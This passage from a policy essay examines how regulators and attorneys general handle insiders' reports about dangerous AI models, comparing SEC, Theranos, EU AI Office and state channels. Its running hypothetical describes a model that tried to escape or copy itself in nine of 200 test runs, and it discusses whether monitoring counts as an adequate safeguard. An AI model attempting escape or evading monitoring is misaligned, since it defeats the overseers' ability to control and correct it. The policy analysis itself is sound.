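| The lawyers get a remedy in only 60% of referred cases, but still 80% of their own | 74% |
| When a referral fails, the skilled office still tries by itself and succeeds 30% of the time | 29% |

Referral is therefore most useful for reports that lawyers can't follow, and adds very little for others. The fourth row matters because lawyers may be less keen to pursue a case that another office found, or may receive it too late to do much.

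The example understates the unskilled office's disadvantage because it ignores the time lawyers spend on false alarms. The unskilled office gives its lawyers 32 cases, of which five are serious, while the skilled office would give them 18, of which nine are serious. If the lawyers could take only 16 cases and chose them at random, the unskilled office would remedy two dangers instead of four.

The example also assumes that the office would receive the same 100 reports whatever its reputation, and that referrals are lost at random. If most of the lost referrals concerned the largest companies, the 70% or 80% that got through might not include the most important cases.

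### Harry Markopolos and the SEC

The SEC had strong legal powers and plenty of investigators when Harry Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst, first complained about Bernard Madoff in May 2000. Madoff managed billions of dollars and reported steady gains almost every month, whatever the stock market did. Markopolos wrote again in 2001 and in October 2005. By then he had about 30 warning signs and thought it "highly likely" that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. For example, Madoff's supposed strategy needed an unrealistic volume of stock options. The scheme collapsed in December 2008.

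The SEC (2009) published a 477-page report in which its Inspector General examined how the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. In a passage quoted by Corporate Law and Governance (2009), he counted three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's firm, none of them "thorough and competent". He found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff had influenced the staff. According to Posner's *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled*, the agency had received six detailed complaints.

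The SEC's Boston office didn't pursue Markopolos's first complaint, and the New York office rejected his second a day after receiving it. The staff who investigated the third were inexperienced and spent much of their time on whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser. They understood that question, but it was much less important than the one Markopolos had asked. An attorney general's office could easily do the same with an AI report and investigate a late form because nobody there could follow the logs.

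The staff also relied heavily on Madoff's own explanations, and accepted them even when he contradicted himself. They never obtained records from the clearinghouse that tracks share ownership, although the Inspector General thought that doing so would very probably have exposed the fraud. At one point, two teams from different offices were examining the firm without knowing about each other, until Madoff told one of them.

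The SEC's failed examinations of Madoff's business did more harm than no examinations would have. Madoff told potential investors that the agency had examined his business, and some found this reassuring. An AI company could cite a closed inquiry in the same way.

One SEC employee in Boston, Ed Manion, understood Markopolos's analysis and urged colleagues to take it up. But the decision belonged to the New York office, where Madoff's firm was based. The SEC failed to combine Manion's expertise with that office's power to act, even though both were within the same agency.

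An employee of a frontier AI company can point to internal records. That is a large advantage over Markopolos, whom the SEC's staff discounted partly because he was an outsider working from Madoff's reported returns. In other respects the AI case is harder. The SEC could have checked Markopolos's claim with the clearinghouse, but the records of an unreleased model's behavior are usually on the company's own computers. Running a Ponzi scheme is also plainly illegal, so the SEC had every power it needed once it recognized one. And it had eight years to correct its mistake, while an office that misjudges a report about an imminent release may have only weeks.

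### The Theranos complaint

Theranos was a California company that said it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. In September 2015 Erika Cheung, who had worked in its laboratory, wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories. She described staff throwing out inconvenient results when they checked the accuracy of the company's machines, and inspectors arrived within days.

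In a letter to Theranos on January 25, 2016, CMS listed serious deficiencies and said one group of them put patients in "immediate jeopardy". In July the agency announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate and bar the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

CMS could act because its inspectors knew how to read quality-control records and had the right to see them. It probably would have inspected Theranos around that time anyway, since laboratories need recertifying every two years. But an inspector with skill and legal power can still miss a great deal if no insider says where to look. An inspection in December 2013 had not found the problem. Employees later told *The Wall Street Journal* that the state inspector saw only the room with ordinary commercial machines, and that managers had told staff not to enter or leave the other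 room.

In March 2014, another employee, Tyler Shultz, wrote under a false name to New York State's laboratory regulator about how Theranos handled the samples that regulators use to check a laboratory's accuracy. An official there immediately recognized the practice as a form of cheating, but no public action against the company followed until after Cheung's letter 18 months later. The New York office had the expertise to assess the complaint, but the laboratory was in California.

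CMS had detailed federal standards to apply, so its inspectors could compare a machine's errors with a permitted limit. No law sets a limit on how many times an AI model may try to escape in 200 test runs. No American office can enter a frontier developer's premises unannounced to test a model, and developers have no license that an office could revoke. Theranos was already testing patients, so the inspectors could look for harm under way, while an insider at an AI company may be reporting something that hasn't happened yet.

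### Reports that need little technical skill

An office of lawyers can assess some important AI reports without help. In 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements seemed to require staff to seek permission before taking concerns to regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that its policy had never barred such disclosures and published the policy a few months later. Judging that dispute required reading a contract, which an employment lawyer would probably have done better than an AI researcher.

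A false statement about a safety test can be nearly as simple. In an anonymous AIWI case from April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had run safety tests on earlier versions of its models and not on the versions it released. SB 53 didn't exist then. If a large developer did this today and announced that it had tested the released model, an investigator could compare the announcement with the version numbers and dates in the test records. The law would protect any employee who reported a mismatch, which LawAI describes as a first.

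In the invented example, an unskilled office might recognize nine out of 10 reports of a clear false statement. Every referral would then have to get through for the two offices together to do as well as that office alone, and each transfer would add delay and another chance of a leak. An insider with this kind of report should therefore go straight to the lawyers.

Some technical questions would come up later, because SB 53 forbids only *materially* false statements. The company could argue that the two versions were almost identical, and an expert might agree. But by then the office would have opened a case and secured the records, and it could hire an expert in the usual way.

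The San Francisco researcher can't frame her report like this, because her company described its tests honestly. She could still make it easier for a lawyer to follow. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. If she asked an expert how worrying such a rate of attempts would be, she could send the office her logs with a plain explanation, including why 4.5% is high.

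## Designs that join legal power to technical skill

An insider's report about a dangerous model needs a reader who understands it and an official who can act on it. The European Union employs both in one office, while California keeps them in separate offices that may pass reports to each other. Any attorney general can also hire or consult experts without involving another agency.

### How a report moves through the EU AI Office

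The EU AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in late November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members of companies that make general-purpose models may use it, as Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People who work outside the EU may use it too.

The insider uploads her documents and gets a secure inbox, through which the office's staff can ask her questions without learning her name. Staff usually need to ask questions about a technical report, and an anonymous letter wouldn't let them. If the San Francisco researcher sent in her logs of the nine escape attempts, an evaluator would want to know what instructions the model had before deciding whether the attempts meant anything.

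According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), three staff members receive every report and need the insider's consent before sharing identifying details with third parties. AIWI advised on the tool's policies, so its praise for them isn't fully independent. It acknowledges that it can't check how well the protections work in practice.

Pingen also gives the office's deadlines. If an insider had filed a report on Monday, September 7, 2026, the office should have confirmed receipt by September 16 and told her by September 25 whether it was competent to handle the case. Feedback on any action would have been due in early December, or in March 2027 in an exceptional case. The office can act faster, but no deadline requires it to.

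The office welcomes information about breaches of the AI Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An insider therefore doesn't have to work out which article her employer has broken before contacting the office. If the matter belongs to a national authority, the office refers it there.

She does have to choose the right form. The European Commission's separate complaint tool requires a name and contact details and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a third channel, which also requires a name. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps files from that channel for 10 years after closing them and the accused company can get access to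 the file to defend itself.

### The Whistleblower Directive

When the European Commission opened its whistleblower tool for the AI Act, it warned that no law yet protected people from employer retaliation if they broke a nondisclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act (reproduced in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*). On August 2, 2026, such reports came under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that requires member states to ban retaliation.

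Koivula and Koch describe the protection in a guide for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The protection covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. The insider needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. If her employer then punishes her, it has to prove that the punishment had nothing to do with the report. She may reveal trade secrets when that is necessary to expose the breach and serves the public interest. She may go public if the authorities fail to respond properly within three months, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors or public disclosure.

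The EU amended the AI Act less than a month before the Act's whistleblower protection was due to begin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change Article 87, which applies the Whistleblower Directive to the AI Act, or the general start date of August 2, 2026. The rules for general-purpose models were already in force, so the delay hardly affects an insider at a frontier developer.

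National law is a bigger worry, because a directive works through the laws that each member state passes, and an employee who loses her job sues in a national court. Every member state had adopted a whistleblower law by July 2025, but Koivula and Koch note that a 2024 Commission review found gaps in several countries, and they expect some countries to be late in adding the AI Act. An insider in such a country could argue that Article 87 protects her anyway, because it is part of a regulation, which applies directly, but she might have to win that argument in court before she got her job back.

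Before the tool opened, Koivula and Koch expected that reporting to a national authority would give the strongest protection. Article 6 of the directive largely resolves this concern by giving people who report to an EU office the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

The San Francisco researcher would get none of this protection, because her employment contract isn't under EU law. SB 53 wouldn't protect her for reporting to EU officials either, and American immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials probably doesn't cover foreign ones. AIWI suggests that Americans might still use the tool for its confidentiality and expertise, and that some could gain protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders. That requires a separate procedure and a lawyer, and without it she would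 have only anonymity to protect her.

### What the office can do about a model

California's Attorney General struggles to act on a danger that breaks no law. The EU AI Office has this problem less often, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks (large-scale risks that come with those capabilities). The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this group. That threshold is one-tenth of SB 53's. A company that knows its model might escape and releases it without adequate safeguards may therefore be in breach, even if it has described every test honestly. If the company replied that its monitoring was an adequate safeguard, the office would need to test the monitoring, which it has the power to do.

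| Article of the AI Act | Power over general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, request access to it or its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the work |
| 93 | Require a company to comply or to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

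Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not use these powers until August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes that date as the end of the grace period. For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

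Under Article 93, the office can also require mitigation if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. No American office has an equivalent power. The EU office's power extends to American companies because the act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

EU law is weak on models that are not yet on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the Hugging Face breach fell into a legally murky area because the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. Koivula and Koch also think it unclear whether the Whistleblower Directive covers a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model. California's SB 53 is stronger because it requires large developers to assess that risk and send summaries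 to the state. An insider worried about an ongoing experiment might therefore get a clearer legal answer under California law than under EU law.

The 2026 regulation gave the office more intrusive powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, than over the models underneath them. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy and seal records, question staff, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Because OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model that runs it, the office could inspect the company's European premises over the chatbot. The regulation lets the office use what it finds for any purpose of the AI Act, which probably includes a case about the model. But frontier developers presumably keep most of their test records in the United States, so an inspection in the EU might not find much.

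The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents companies that received them. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Sending similar questions to many companies at once is also a good way to protect a source. If the office had included a question about how often a model tried to copy itself, the San Francisco researcher's managers would have had no special reason to suspect a leak.

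*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further detail about their safety incidents. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers yet.

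### The office's staff and political position

The unit that enforces these rules had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October it had about 40. UK AISI, which has no enforcement work, already had more than twice as many technical staff in 2025. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a Czech news item, reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030. It predicts that until then the office will mostly act on complaints and tips, because it can't audit companies systematically. If that is right, insiders matter more to the office than they would to a better-staffed one, but the office also has fewer people to follow up on their reports.

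The 2026 regulation states that the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. The statement is in the preamble, so nobody can enforce it.

A scientific panel of independent experts, who can't work for an AI developer, gives the office some technical skill. The panel can send the office a formal alert about a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level. The office can then evaluate the model itself or appoint panel members to do it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, chairs the panel. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

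Three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned in an open letter that the strictest duties still depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. One of the nonprofits, Pour Demain, employs Abra Ganz, who advised on the whistleblower tool, so people close to the design also doubt that the office can yet verify what it receives.

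The office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission also promotes the European AI industry and has to deal with a US government that opposes international regulation of AI. Uuk relays a *New York Times* report which found that worries about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had not decided whether to regulate more strongly. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. An American developer has less influence over the Commission than over CAISI, which depends on the developer for access to its models. But a large fine on that developer could become part of a trade dispute, and commissioners with no interest in AI would then weigh in on the fine.

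The European Commission doesn't appear to have published how many reports the tool has received. Ganz and Koch recommend that every office taking disclosures publish the number of cases, how long they took and their outcomes. Until the Commission does this, outsiders can't tell whether the tool has led to any investigations.

### California's referral clause

SB 53, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the Attorney General or Cal OES send a covered employee's report or a company incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies.

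This lets the San Francisco researcher avoid the question of whether CAISI counts as a "federal authority". She can write to the California Attorney General, who can then send the logs to CAISI, which is plainly part of the federal government.

The Attorney General may refer a report to CAISI but doesn't have to. There is no deadline for a referral, the Attorney General has no duty to tell the researcher whether one was made, and CAISI doesn't have to reply. Callers to the Attorney General's hotline are slightly better off because the office must refer their calls to the appropriate authority, although it could decide that it is that authority. In the hypothetical example of 100 reports, the two offices together did better than the lawyers alone only if more than about 56% of referrals got through.

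The clause doesn't mention other states or foreign governments, so it is unclear whether the Attorney General could rely on it to send her logs to UK AISI, the office best equipped to judge them.

Neither California nor CAISI appears to have announced a working agreement. A useful one would name a contact on each side and a secure way to send files, set a deadline for a first opinion, and forbid CAISI from telling the company without the state's consent. It would also have to address court testimony, because Commerce Department employees generally need the department's permission to testify about their official work in a case that doesn't involve the United States. Without that permission, California might get an excellent analysis from CAISI but be unable to call its author as a witness. The department could also stop helping at any time, and it is part of an administration that is challenging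 state AI laws.

Other laws make referral compulsory. The US Office of Special Counsel takes disclosures from federal employees and has 45 days to decide whether there is a substantial likelihood that a disclosure is correct. If there is, it must send the disclosure to the head of the agency concerned, who has to investigate and report back, normally within 60 days, though agencies often get extensions. The employee can then comment on the findings. The office that receives the disclosure doesn't need to understand nuclear waste or aircraft maintenance in depth, because a named official has to answer it by a certain date. (The agency is investigating itself, which is the obvious drawback, and California wouldn't have that problem with CAISI.)

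Writing deadlines like these into SB 53 would add little burden, since California is likely to get only a few reports a year. Requiring replies would be harder because a state can't order a federal office to respond, so California would need either CAISI's agreement or a technical office of its own.

### New York and Illinois

New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to report safety incidents to the new office within 72 hours, and the office can make rules and charge developers for its costs. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the act, which is due to take effect in January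 2027.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives companies' incident reports | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Pursues penalties | California Attorney General, in court | New York's attorney general, in court | European Commission |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

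The Department of Financial Services is better suited to this work than an emergency agency in one respect. Its staff already examine reluctant companies, and it has enforced detailed cybersecurity rules on banks since 2017. But they have no more experience than Cal OES with models that misbehave in tests. Charging developers gives the office a source of money that can grow with the industry, though a department that depends on fees from a handful of companies will face complaints if they object to the amount.

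Like California, New York needs its two offices to communicate, since the staff who read incident reports can't sue under the act. An insider has a wider choice of whom to tell, because New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who warn almost any public body of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That would include both state offices and CAISI. Employees are normally expected to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer first, but there are exceptions, including for an imminent and serious danger.

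Illinois's general law, as quoted by Bullock and Arnold, similarly protects an employee who believes in good faith that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The employee needn't work on safety or estimate whether more than 50 people might die. Her protection therefore depends much less on which office the state's new AI framework puts in charge.

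### Bringing experts into a legal office

An attorney general who doesn't want to rely on another agency can hire technologists, as California's has begun to do. Pay is the main obstacle. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing median total pay for engineers at Anthropic of about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. That leaves roughly $240,000 to $310,000 in cash, probably still more than a state would offer. An office could attract people who are tired of the industry or want a few years of public service, but it would have to replace them often.

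Several states could share the cost of specialists. Suppose 15 attorneys general, the number in the coalition that wrote to OpenAI in 2026, paid for six specialists at $300,000 each and another $1.2 million for computing and overheads. Each state would pay $200,000 a year, less than it would pay to hire one specialist on its own. The National Association of Attorneys General already runs funds from past settlements that help states pay for experts, so the administration wouldn't be new.

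Europe joins legal power to technical skill on a small scale, since member states can call on experts from the scientific panel. The 2026 regulation simplified the fees, so a national authority pays an expert what the Commission would pay for the same work.

A shared pool of experts would have trouble keeping reports confidential. Each state has its own public records law, and SB 53's exemption for a covered employee's report binds only California. It would be safer for the experts to work as consultants to the state that received the report, under that state's rules, than as employees of another state. The states would also have to agree on whose case came first, since a pool with one virologist couldn't help Texas and California in the same week. Politics could make it harder for them to agree.

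The simplest way to get an expert opinion is to ask a question that contains no secrets. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders do this. The insider and AIWI jointly choose a panel of experts, who discuss the question with her anonymously through a secure platform. If the San Francisco researcher asked about how often her model tried to escape, the experts could ask whether the test rewarded the model for staying online. She would learn whether her concern is justified before risking her job over it.

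Joint selection lets her exclude an expert who used to work with her manager. But the experts see only what she tells them, so they can't catch a mistake in how she read her own logs. AIWI isn't a recipient under SB 53 either, so the act wouldn't protect her if she accidentally disclosed something confidential. In a small field, an expert might recognize a distinctive test even from a vague description.

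An attorney general's office could consult experts in the same way, without naming the company. This would work less well, because whoever writes the question has to know which details matter. The office could let the insider draft the question, or ask her to answer the experts' follow-up questions through an anonymous inbox like the EU's.

Koivula and Koch describe another service, run by the nonprofit Psst, for insiders who aren't sure whether to report at all. Insiders can leave encrypted information in a digital "Safe" and ask Psst to contact them only if someone else raises a similar concern. Two engineers who each saw half of a problem could then come forward together, though at a small company there may never be a second person who raises the concern.

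### Whether one office should do both jobs

AIWI values the EU channel because insiders can anonymously bring a concern to an office that has both the experts to assess it and the power to intervene. Bullock and Arnold, who proposed a single hotline or office for AI disclosures, see great value in building a government's ability to respond quickly before it is needed, because nobody knows which risks future systems will pose.

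The British government took the opposite view when it launched UK AISI in 2023, stating that the institute was not a regulator. One practical argument for this is that companies may show less to an office that can punish them. Another is that an office that has approved a company's safeguards has a reason to overlook later evidence that they don't work. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but can't regulate airlines, and Congress made it fully independent in 1974 partly so that it could criticize the regulators.

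The accident board is a good model, but following it would mean changing CAISI and UK AISI. The board is independent of the regulator and cannot punish anyone, but it can issue subpoenas and take charge of the wreckage, so it doesn't depend on the airline's cooperation. An AI institute on the same pattern would have a legal right to the model and the logs, and would leave fines and lawsuits to others. Companies would probably resist this much more than voluntary testing, but they couldn't end it by refusing to cooperate.

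Staff in a merged office still have to refer reports to one another. At the EU AI Office, the three people who receive reports have to persuade colleagues to spend time on them. The SEC missed Madoff's fraud even though it had both an analyst who understood the complaint and investigators with subpoena power.

A joint intake desk would be a smaller change than a merger. One lawyer and one evaluator would read each report together on the day it arrived, and each could send it to their own office. The Federal Trade Commission runs a shared database of consumer complaints that state and federal investigators can search once their agencies sign a confidentiality agreement. Reports about frontier models are far too sensitive to share that widely, but only a handful of people need to read them. California could start with an evaluator from Cal OES and a lawyer from the Attorney General's office,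 because SB 53 already lets the two offices share a covered employee's report.
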